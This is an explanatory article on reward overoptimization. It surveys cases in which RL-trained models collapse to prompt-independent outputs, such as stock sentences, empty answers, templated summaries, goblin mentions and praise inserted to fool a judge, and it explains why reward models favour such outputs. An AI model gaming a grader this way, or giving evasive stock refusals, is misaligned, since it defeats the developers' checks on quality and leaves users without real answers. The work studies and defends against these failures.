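# Prompt-independent outputs as a sign of reward overoptimization

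## What is reward overoptimization, and when is an output prompt-independent?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, and long training against it can produce a model that gives the same high-scoring response to every prompt. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), for example, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues trained a small model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, with a second model as grader. Within 100 training steps, the grade jumped to 1.0 while the share of problems solved dropped to 0%. Whatever the problem, the model now wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response scored well because the grader checked for wrong steps, and the response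 contained no mathematics that could be wrong.

Repeated output is of interest as a warning sign of reward overoptimization because it is easy to spot. An engineer can notice a repeated sentence by reading ten outputs, but finding out that a reward no longer tracks quality usually takes a better measure of quality than the one used in training, which engineers tend to lack. How good the warning sign is depends on how closely the loss of that link between reward and quality coincides with responses that no longer depend on the prompt.

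### The models and the scores

The policy π is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it defines a probability distribution over responses y. The reference model π_ref is the same model before reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices so that it scores any response to a prompt with a single number, then train the policy using that score. Some developers instead prompt a language model, called a judge, to grade responses.

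Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on a verifier to decide whether an answer is correct. For code, the verifier can be a set of unit tests, and for mathematics, a program that compares the final answer with a stored solution. Where no program can make the comparison, a language model can act as the judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that takes the question, a reference answer and the response, and returns yes (reward 1) or no (reward 0). Rewards from such a judge are somewhat less verifiable than the name RLVR suggests. In one of the paper's training runs, the policy's responses shrank to stock openers such as "Solution", and the judge kept returning yes.

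All of these scores are proxy rewards. They stand in for a quality that nobody can compute cheaply.

### Two curves

As training continues, the proxy reward rises, while true quality typically rises at first and then flattens or falls. Reward overoptimization is training past the point where true quality stops rising. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, where the training data are too narrow for the later test. Fresh prompts expose overfitting, but a flawed reward model can keep giving high scores on fresh prompts.

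The quality curve is expensive to measure because it needs human judgements at many points in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. This let them optimize a policy against a proxy and track its gold score throughout.

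The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point (the distance is the KL divergence, defined below). The constant a governs the early gain and b the decay. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain back at zero when d is e times larger, about 2.7. So if the fit holds that far out, a policy whose KL divergence is some 7.4 times that of the best policy has lost everything training gave it. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out.

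Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this design is limited because the gold reward is itself a model's score. The experiment cannot measure any gap between that score and what people want.

Later work has mostly found the same shape, with some variation:

- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how far more preference data helps. The best attainable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That is slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this quantity by a factor of only 1.4. They selected among, or reweighted, ready-made samples, however, and trained no policy.
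- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the two curves without any gold model. Accuracy on reasoning problems dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept climbing.
- In one run by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, there was hardly a hill at all. The reward of a small vision-language model rose while a much stronger model's ratings of its answers steadily worsened.
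- *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the familiar downturn with ordinary judges, but policies trained with judges that reason before grading scored very high with the gold-standard judge.

The last result suggests that a better proxy can delay the downturn in the gold score past the end of training, though it also uses a model as the gold judge.

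### The training objective

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for drifting. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give the standard RLHF objective, which in slightly simpler notation is

maximize over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

x is a prompt from the training set, and y is a response that the policy samples for it. E is the average over both, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model almost never gives. The second term is the KL penalty, also averaged over prompts, and β sets its strength.

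The ideal policy under this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. As a stress test, Yao and colleagues built a reward that gives +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, whatever the prompt. If the reference model gives that phrase to some prompt once in a thousand responses, the ideal policy gives it 29% of the time with β = 1 and over 99% with β = 0.5. On another prompt, where the reference model gives the phrase once in a million responses, the ideal policy with β = 0.5 gives it only 14% of the time. The penalty thus preserves some of the reference model's sensitivity to the prompt even when the reward has none, whereas with β at zero the ideal policy would give the phrase on every prompt.

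Many experiments set the KL penalty to zero, including the main runs of Gao and colleagues and those of Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which later sections draw on. It is unclear how much the penalty helps. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit. In their runs the gold score depended only on that distance, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

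Neither term of the objective compares responses across prompts, so training does not penalize a policy for producing the same response to different prompts, as long as the response scores well for each one.

### Degrees and levels of prompt-independence

An output is prompt-independent when its probability hardly changes with the prompt, so prompt independence is a matter of degree. Lyu and colleagues tracked fixed strings such as a lone "{" and dated the start of exploitation to the point where wrong but accepted responses of one kind had risen by five percentage points in two successive checks. At that point, nearly all the other responses may still be ordinary attempts at the problem. Prompt independence also depends on the range of prompts considered. If a model answers every mathematics question with the same stock sentence but still translates French properly, that sentence is prompt-independent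 only over mathematics questions.

It is also a matter of level, since part of a response can freeze while the rest goes on adapting:

- The whole response repeats, as in the AIME run.
- The final answer repeats. The working may differ from problem to problem, but the number at the end is always the same.
- A phrase repeats, for example an opening compliment in front of an otherwise suitable reply.
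- The topic repeats in new words each time, so that a search for identical strings finds nothing.
- The format repeats: the same headings, the same bullet points, the same length.

Developers often ask for repetition at the lower levels. For example, a mathematics model told to put its final answer in a box should do so for every problem. A feature that stays the same across prompts is suspicious only where a good response would have changed it to suit the prompt.

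### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory puts numbers on the degree. Entropy, H(Y), measures how uncertain an observer is about the response before seeing it, when the prompt is unknown too. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the prompt. It measures within-prompt diversity, the variation among repeated responses to one prompt. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is how much a response tells the observer about which prompt produced it, and it is zero if outputs ignore the prompt. The three obey an identity:

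H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X).

This example uses two equally common prompts, "What is the capital of Peru?" and "How many legs does a spider have?", and three policies that each choose between two responses with equal probability.

| Policy | H(Y) | I(X;Y) | H(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer in one of two wordings ("Lima" or "It is Lima"; "Eight" or "It has eight") | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
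| Gives the right answer in one fixed wording, or else "Great question!" | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Gives "Great question!" or "Let me think.", whichever the prompt | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

By the bottom row of the table, the policy's responses no longer depend on the question, but the last column has not changed. An engineer who monitors only the variety of responses to each prompt would see nothing wrong. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) make this point about the reasoning that models write before they act. They use the term "template collapse" for reasoning that varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the prompt.

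Within-prompt diversity can also vanish while mutual information stays high. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a reward for matching the model's own majority answer drives the policy towards a single answer on a given prompt. The policy may still give different answers to different prompts, which can keep mutual information high.

The same calculation works if Y is only the final answer, the first sentence, or the format. A part of the response can never carry more information about the prompt than the whole does, so if the whole carries none, neither does any part. But an opening line that is the same for every prompt is little evidence that the rest of the response is too.

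### Two rates

Using prompt-independent outputs as a sign of overoptimization raises two easily confused questions: how often overoptimization produces such outputs, and how often such outputs indicate overoptimization.

Prompt-independent outputs can appear in most overoptimized runs even when most of the runs that show them are healthy. Suppose 10 of 100 training runs overoptimize, and prompt-independent outputs appear in 8 of those 10 and in 9 of the 90 healthy runs. The sign then appears in 80% of the overoptimized runs, but only 8 of the 17 runs that show it are overoptimized.

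Overoptimization does not always produce prompt-independent outputs. In the same study as the AIME collapse, Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a different grader, and its reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while its accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. This policy wrote elaborate, faulty solutions and did not settle on a single sentence, so a search for repeated responses would have missed the problem. A search for a repeated style might have caught it, because 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the team reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics.

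Template collapse complicates the reverse inference, from prompt-independent outputs to reward overoptimization. Wang, Gui and colleagues trace the collapse to prompts on which all the sampled responses earn nearly the same reward. The reward then gives the update almost no direction, and terms that don't account for the prompt, including the KL penalty, dominate. On their account, this can happen even when the reward is correct.

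There is little data on how often overoptimization or prompt-independent outputs arise naturally. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 of their 36 main runs, but in nearly all 36 they had planted the fixed strings in the policy's earlier training. Without planting, only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting model fell into any of the 14 families of strings they studied, and the three control runs showed no exploitation. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compared individual responses between successive checkpoints (saved stages of training) and classed 14.45% of the changes under an aggressive training setting as reward hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, such cases were not visible in the checkpoint averages. A run can overoptimize on some prompts while it improves on others, so both rates will depend on whether one counts runs or prompts.

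## What have affected models produced?

The recorded cases range in severity from a model that gave the same useless response to every prompt to one that mentioned goblins too often. OpenAI counted the goblin mentions, but most of the other reports rely on a few printed examples and the authors' assertion that the content kept recurring. Measurements of quality are also incomplete, although some failures, such as an empty response to a mathematics problem, are obvious without a benchmark.

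### Empty and unfinished answers

In the AIME run and the run that collapsed to "Solution", a judge graded the whole response. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution, which gives the policy more detailed feedback. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one to train three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked the steps of worked solutions as right or wrong.

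With the process reward alone, the policies Cheng and colleagues trained ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The team discovered the problem by checking final answers against stored solutions, without using the results in training. Around step 270 of one run, the score for correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward rose. Before that, training had worked, and the best checkpoint raised the average score on five benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%. The team saw the same ending in every run that relied on the process reward alone. They attribute it to the reward model processing text from left to right and scoring each step without information about whether anything follows, so "Thank you." can earn a high score even when it is the entire answer.

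In two other failures in the same study, the responses still addressed the problem. In one setup, the training algorithm added up the scores of all the steps, and the policy learned to plan without calculating. One printed response to a trigonometry problem has seven steps about which identities to use but never works out a number. Runs with this setup collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen to about 30%, well below where it started. A search for repeated text would probably have missed this failure, because the plans discuss the specific problem.

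In the other setup, a poorly chosen baseline penalized responses with more steps. The policy responded by leaving out the blank lines between steps, so that the whole solution counted as a single step. Only the format was the same regardless of the prompt. The printed example is still a long calculation specific to its problem, finding a triangle's median, though it arrives at √545 instead of 30.

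Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reused the training method to compare process reward models that differed in their labels. One learned from the human labels in PRM800K. Another learned from the same solutions without those labels, using the probabilities that a language model gives to marking each step right or wrong. A third learned in the ordinary supervised way, but from labels that the label-free model had produced. Each served as the only reward for the same 7-billion-parameter policy, with different results:

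| Process reward model | What the policy ended up writing | Did the content still depend on the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human labels | Nothing, or a couple of line breaks. Later in one run, stock instructions such as "define them clearly" | No |
| Learned without labels | One sensible opening step, after which the response stopped | Yes, in most of the printed examples |
| Learned from the label-free model's labels | A full solution written as one long step | Yes, and the printed answer is correct |

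The collapse to empty responses came around iteration 30, and the one-step responses appeared around iteration 100. In both cases, the training curves show a sharp drop in average response length. Each training batch held eight responses to each of 64 problems, so the drop is decent evidence that the short responses had spread across many problems. It is stronger evidence than a single printed example but weaker than a count of the short responses.

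The one-step responses are a borderline case. Gadetsky and colleagues print six of them, all with rewards between 0.94 and 0.99. Asked for the values of n that satisfy |2n − 7| = 3, the policy gives the two equations to solve and stops. Five of the six restate an equation, a number or an inequality from the question. The sixth, on counting triangles, only recites the triangle inequality, which would fit any question about triangles. An observer could usually match the response to its question, so the mutual information between questions and responses is still high, yet none of the six gives an answer. The same one-step format also appeared in good responses, the long single-step solutions, which do give an answer.

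The benchmark scores in this study come from checkpoints saved before the policies began to exploit the reward, or from runs in which they never did. The study reports no accuracy figures for the collapsed policies. The team could not evaluate three combinations of policy and reward because they collapsed too quickly.

The two studies got different results from adding a verifiable reward. Cheng and colleagues got stable training by adding one on a tenth of the problems. Gadetsky and colleagues tried the same mixture with the reward model trained on human labels, and all three of their policies still collapsed. In one comparison, the policy collapsed earlier with the verifiable reward than without it.

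### The same picture for every animal

Image generators can also produce outputs that no longer depend on the prompt. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model, to score well with the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates pictures from 1 to 10. Their 45 prompts were the names of common animals. The pictures improved at first, but with more training the model produced very similar pictures that all scored highly.

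Their method directly computes how a small change to the image model would change the reward, rather than using reinforcement learning. *PRDP* (2024) reports the same outcome for DDPO, which does use reinforcement learning. After 250 passes of training on the 45 animal names, with the same aesthetic predictor and no KL penalty, DDPO produced similar images for all the prompts.

The aesthetic predictor receives the picture but not the prompt, so a beautiful picture of a horse scores just as well when the user asked for a cat. If one picture scores higher than all others, it earns the highest reward for all 45 prompts, and only something outside the reward can make the model draw the requested animal. The *PRDP* method includes a KL penalty, and with β = 10 its pictures became more attractive and still showed the right animal. This is consistent with the penalty's role in the training objective,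 but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect.

Clark and colleagues also tried rewards trained on people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. They report that with one of these, Human Preference Score v2, the animals became more colourful and less like photographs.

The evidence for the collapse is grids of sample pictures, which the researchers inspected by eye. Neither paper reports human ratings of the collapsed models, but a model has failed at the task if its pictures don't depend on which animal the user asked for. The repeated content can also look bad. In an example from *VARD* (2025), tuning directly on a reward without a KL penalty eventually produced texture-like noise, and the model could no longer draw what the prompt described. *PAST* (August 2026) still called reward exploitation in image models an unresolved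 problem and listed uniform patterns among its symptoms.

### Summaries that beg for help

One of the earliest examples in text comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model had learned from people's choices between summaries. To see how far they could optimize against an early version of it, the team trained a series of policies with KL penalties of different strengths and asked human labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people.

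Light optimization improved the summaries. Labelers' ratings fell with further optimization, and the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preference. The appendix prints eight summaries from a policy at the far end of that range, with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point. All eight contain the phrase "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thought" and the word "dumbass", and close with an appeal to the reader. Five end in exactly "pls halp".

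Although the summaries share this template, each still mentions the subject of its post, such as the broken fridge, the roommate who pockets the rent or the man who wants to take up gymnastics. A reader could usually identify the subject from the opening words but would learn almost nothing about the post from the last few.

The template also seems to have changed what the summaries claim. Six of the eight mention a compromise that someone had already tried or offered, while none of the eight human-written summaries beside them does. The full posts are not printed with the summaries, so a few of the compromises may be real, but it is unlikely that all six are.

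This is the best-documented of the early cases because the drop in quality was found in human judgments rather than another model's scores. Eight samples chosen for an appendix show that the wording recurred across very different posts, but not what share of the policy's summaries followed the template.

### Stories that turn into weddings

Another case from OpenAI is known only from an anecdote by Paul Christiano, who worked there at the time. He recalled that he and his colleagues had accidentally overoptimized a language model against a reward for positive sentiment. The model ended up describing a wedding party whatever story it was given to continue.

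The transition to a wedding usually made sense within the story. At least once, though, the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The prompts all came from a collection of fiction, so the claim that every prompt led to a wedding covers only prompts of that kind.

A likely explanation is that the sentiment scorer was weak and gave its most confident positive scores to weddings. The beginning of the story then did not affect which ending scored best, much as the name of the animal did not affect the aesthetic predictor.

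This case is often retold, but it should carry little weight as evidence because it comes without samples, counts or quality ratings. Unlike the other text cases, it illustrates how a model can repeat a topic in different words, since each wedding could have its own guests, setting and phrasing.

### Comforting phrases and stock refusals

In the next group of cases, the model answers the question but adds text that it also adds to other answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early Anthropic method for training a model to avoid harmful responses with less human labeling. People compared responses for helpfulness, while a language model compared them for harmlessness using written principles, such as choosing the response that a wise and polite person would give. The researchers trained a reward model on both sets of comparisons, then used it for reinforcement learning.

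When Bai and colleagues trained models too long against this reward, some became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions. Others added boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most responses in red-teaming, which is testing with prompts meant to provoke harmful output.

In the printed example, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model firmly rejects the idea and explains why, which is a good answer, but then adds, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." This reassurance is out of place because the user had not said anything about feeling worthless. A search for the exact quoted phrase would miss this response, because boilerplate can vary in wording.

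Bai and colleagues say that the language appeared in response to most red-teaming prompts, but they give no count and report no measured drop in quality linked to it. They noticed the problem by reading responses and judged their repairs mostly the same way. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and they used 16 principles when comparing responses so that no single one would dominate. When the labeling model reasoned before choosing, its stated confidence was usually close to 0 or 100%, so they also limited it to between 40% and 60%, which gave better results.

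The same paper discusses a second stock response. Anthropic's earlier models often answered sensitive questions with refusals such as "I can't answer that". When the company collected the preference data for those models, it asked workers only to pick the more harmless response. A flat refusal does well by that standard, and Bai and colleagues think this probably taught the reward model to favour evasion.

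For the 2022 comparisons, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one when both were harmless. Under these instructions, the harmlessness rating of models trained on the older data declined late in training. The researchers suspect that the models were becoming increasingly evasive. If they are right, the same stock refusal looked like success under the earlier instructions and like overoptimization under the new ones. A repeated response can show what a reward favours, but people still have to judge whether it is the behaviour they wanted.

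### Praise for its own predictions

Judges can reward boilerplate too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, June 2026) describes training language models at Alibaba to imitate the environments in which AI agents work. For example, the model sees a command that an agent has typed into a terminal and must predict what the terminal will print. A judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, including factual accuracy and realism.

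The policy learned to insert praise into its predictions. The paper gives the example "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Such a line looks to the judge like both terminal output and a statement that the prediction is good. The policy also raised its scores by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

Lines of this kind may well be prompt-independent, since they can fit many commands, but the Qwen Team do not show that they were. They give one example, without counting how often the praise appeared or comparing commands that succeeded with commands that failed. That comparison would matter most, because a line announcing success is sometimes the correct prediction and becomes suspicious when it also follows a command that should have produced an error.

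The team say that the praise raised scores without making the predictions more faithful. They do not claim that the predictions became less faithful, and they give no separate measurement of faithfulness.

Their repairs made praise less profitable:

- For some of the training data, a program checked the prediction and returned simply right or wrong. This made up a tenth of the combined reward.
- The judge's instructions separated content with only one correct value from content that could reasonably vary. The judge graded fixed content by exact match, so praise there earned nothing.
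- The judge saw only the text inside the tags that marked the final prediction. Praise in the model's preceding reasoning could no longer reach it.

### Goblins

The smallest repeated unit on record is a single word, and this case also has the most quantitative data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

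After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI does not say how common the words were before the launch.

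The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff found a pattern. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each set by a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's messages). The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

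A playful system prompt might produce some mentions of goblins even if the reward is not at fault. So OpenAI compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

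This explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not the ones that appeared without it. The staff therefore tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, both with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same percentage without it. That percentage rise probably added far fewer mentions without the prompt, assuming the words were much rarer there, as they were in ChatGPT.

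OpenAI also describes how later training could have amplified the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful responses happen to mention creatures. Those responses score highly, so the model produces more of them. Developers then use some of the model's responses for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example text, and this makes the creature words more common still. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with goblins and gremlins. They also found other overused animals and monsters, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

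OpenAI measured the rise in mentions of creatures, their concentration under the Nerdy personality, the reward's bias toward them, and the parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt. It also found mentions of creatures in the fine-tuning data. OpenAI infers that the Nerdy reward caused the wider spread, writing that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. The inference is reasonable, since a reward that favours creatures is a plausible cause and mentions grew together with and without the Nerdy prompt. But OpenAI reports no experiment that repeated the training without this reward, and none that separated the direct effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the fine-tuning data.

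The goblin mentions were only partly independent of the prompt. They depended strongly on the system prompt. If mentions were spread evenly over the ChatGPT responses that contained them, about two thirds of those responses went to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality. It is harder to say how much the mentions depended on the user's question, because OpenAI gives no breakdown by topic. The reward did favor goblin mentions in about three quarters of the datasets, which suggests that this bias was not confined to one kind of task. The rest of each response could still answer the question well.

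OpenAI reports no fall in benchmark scores. It contrasts the goblins with faults that show up as a failing evaluation or a sudden jump in a training metric. People noticed this fault because they kept seeing goblins in responses. In the company's view, one "little goblin" could be charming, but repetition across many conversations was annoying. A benchmark that grades one response at a time would not detect that repetition. The case shows that a reward favoured an irrelevant feature, but it does not show that training had gone past the point of best quality, and nobody published the quality curve needed to tell.

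OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is little evidence about the reward, because removing the prompt that produced most of the goblins would be expected to have the same effect. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's account does not include a goblin count from a model trained without the faulty reward from the start, which would test the explanation directly.

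## Why do reward models reward answers that ignore the question?

Text reward models and judges receive the prompt, unlike the aesthetic predictor behind the near-identical animal pictures, but some still give high scores to responses that fit no particular question. The cause is often a reward shortcut, meaning a feature of the response such as length or a bulleted list that earns reward whether or not it suits the prompt. But even a judge that relies heavily on the question can accept an empty answer.

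### What a preference pair tests

In RLHF, a training example for the reward model typically has a prompt x, a response y_w that people chose and a response y_l that they rejected. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that people choose y_w is

P(y_w beats y_l given x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss is the average of −log P, which depends only on the gap between the two scores.

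The loss depends on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. It never compares the same response under two different prompts, so it doesn't directly measure whether a response fits its own prompt better than another. Preference data do contain some information about fit, since people may reject a response because it misreads the question. But training does little to make the reward model use that information if an easier feature separates the pairs nearly as well.

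*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the chosen response is the longer one 80% of the time. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting words. If it put 80% probability on the longer response every time, its loss would fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to 0.50 without using the prompt. Held-out pairs from the same source would not expose the problem, because length predicts the choice there too.

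The reward model may not even need a common feature to learn to ignore the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that possible responses vastly outnumber training examples, so different examples typically contain different responses. A model can therefore lower the loss by using the responses alone to widen the reward gap within each pair.

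They checked an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, for this fault, using pairs of responses from two datasets that had been part of its training. They replaced each pair's prompt with prompts drawn at random from the same dataset and scored both responses again. The score gaps between the two responses stayed centred around their original values, so the chosen response typically kept its lead even when neither response had anything to do with the prompt. Some of that lead may come from the model memorising these pairs, and the test covers only one model, but it takes little effort and anyone with a reward model can repeat it.

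### The prompt-free and prompt-related parts

Mao and colleagues turn this observation into a measurement. They write the reward as a sum,

r(x, y) = r_rel(x, y) + r_free(y),

where the prompt-free part r_free depends only on the response and the prompt-related part r_rel depends on both. Since the loss uses only gaps, they split the gap between two responses in the same way. Write Δr(x) for the total gap r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). The prompt-free gap is the number Δr_free that satisfies

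E[ σ( Δr(x) − Δr_free ) ] = 1/2.

E averages over prompts, weighting each by how likely it is to go with this pair of responses. After Δr_free is subtracted, the remainder favours neither response on average, so any remaining preference must come from the prompt. The left side falls steadily as Δr_free rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval, without training another model.

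The table applies the formula to the questions about Peru and spiders from the first section. The two responses are a three-sentence answer about Lima and the word "Eight". With two equally weighted prompts, the prompt-free gap is the average of the two total gaps. A positive gap favours the Lima answer.

| Total gap on the Peru question | Total gap on the spider question | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap | Which response wins on spiders? |
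|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 and −3 | "Eight" |
| +3 | −1 | +1 | +2 and −2 | "Eight" |
| +3 | +1 | +2 | +1 and −1 | The Lima answer |

In the bottom row, the reward still depends on the prompt, since the Lima answer leads by less on the spider question. It still wins there because the part of its advantage that doesn't depend on the prompt is larger than the penalty for being off topic. A reward model can therefore favour the same response on every prompt even when its rewards depend on the prompt.

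Averaging each response's reward over prompts fails to isolate the prompt-free part, as Mao and colleagues show with an example. Suppose y₁ scores a million and y₂ scores 0 on one prompt in a thousand, while on all other prompts y₁ scores 0 and y₂ scores 1. The average reward is 1,000 for y₁ and 0.999 for y₂, yet y₂ is better on 99.9% of prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does not change if every score for one prompt shifts by the same amount, so scores from different prompts have no common scale. The formula averages probabilities instead, which here gives a prompt-free gap of about −1, in favour of y₂.

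The method's weak point is how it weights prompts. When Mao and colleagues cannot compute how likely each prompt is to go with a pair, they give the true prompt a fixed weight and share the rest among other sampled prompts. The size of the prompt-free gap therefore depends partly on a weight the researcher picks. If the true prompt gets all the weight, for example, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that a real reward model may not split into a sum at all.

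Their experiments suggest that the measure still detects known shortcuts. They used SHP, a public collection of preference pairs, to build a dataset in which the longer response won 80% of the time, and trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on it. The prompt-free gap grew quickly on pairs where the longer response had won and fell on the others, as one would expect of a model that was learning to favor length.

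In another of their datasets, the better response depended on the prompt. They copied some of the pairs, swapped the winner and loser in each copy, and added a sentence to its prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever justified the swap. A reward model that used the added sentence could have learned both versions. Ordinary training instead produced a model whose prompt-free part strongly favoured the originally rejected responses. The model scored 46.4% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs on which guessing gives about 50%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone.

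The proposed remedy is to train first on pairs whose prompt-free gap is still small and leave the others for later. This brought the score back up to 51.6% on the dataset with the swapped pairs.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Liu and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, changed the training pairs. In their causal diagram, the preference label can depend on a contextual signal, meaning how well each response serves the prompt, and on an artifact, meaning features of the responses alone, such as length, bold type and stock phrases. The reward model should learn only from the contextual signal. The team proves that ordinary pairs cannot always show whether the artifact influences the label. For example, if better answers are always longer, people who want better answers and people who want longer ones would make the same choices.

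Responses from other prompts break that link. For each training example, the team drew two other examples at random and borrowed their responses, which gave 14 new pairs to label by rule:

- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed, the one that belongs wins. This holds even for a response that people had originally rejected.
- If both are borrowed, the pair is a tie.

A long, neatly formatted response now loses to a relevant one whenever it answers a different question. The tie rule also treats two irrelevant responses as equal, so QRM-Llama3-8B was wrong to still score one clearly higher than the other in the prompt-swapping test.

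Before retraining, the team ran their ordinary reward model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, which implies they kept roughly a third of the pairs they checked. Many of these were probably ties, where any confident choice counts as an error. Even so, the error rate is high for a test that only requires noticing which response is on topic.

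The retrained model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Most of the gain came from hard chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. Safety also improved, but reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code. That may explain why the new pairs did not improve reasoning, but it does not explain why they made it worse.

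Policies trained on the new model's choices also did better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with GPT-4's. Their length-corrected win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%. A policy trained with ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from the reward, reached 48.29%, so separating out length seems to account for most of the improvement on this measure.

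To test a shortcut they controlled, the team added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They then generated fresh responses, put the phrase before some of them at random, and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary model picked responses with the phrase more often than the retrained one.

These results are good evidence that ordinary preference training leaves the reward model with shortcuts, and that directly testing whether a response fits the prompt removes some of them. They are weaker evidence about empty outputs. The model can recognize an answer borrowed from another question by its topic, but "Thank you." has no topic, and the rules produce no pairs designed to teach the model to reject it.

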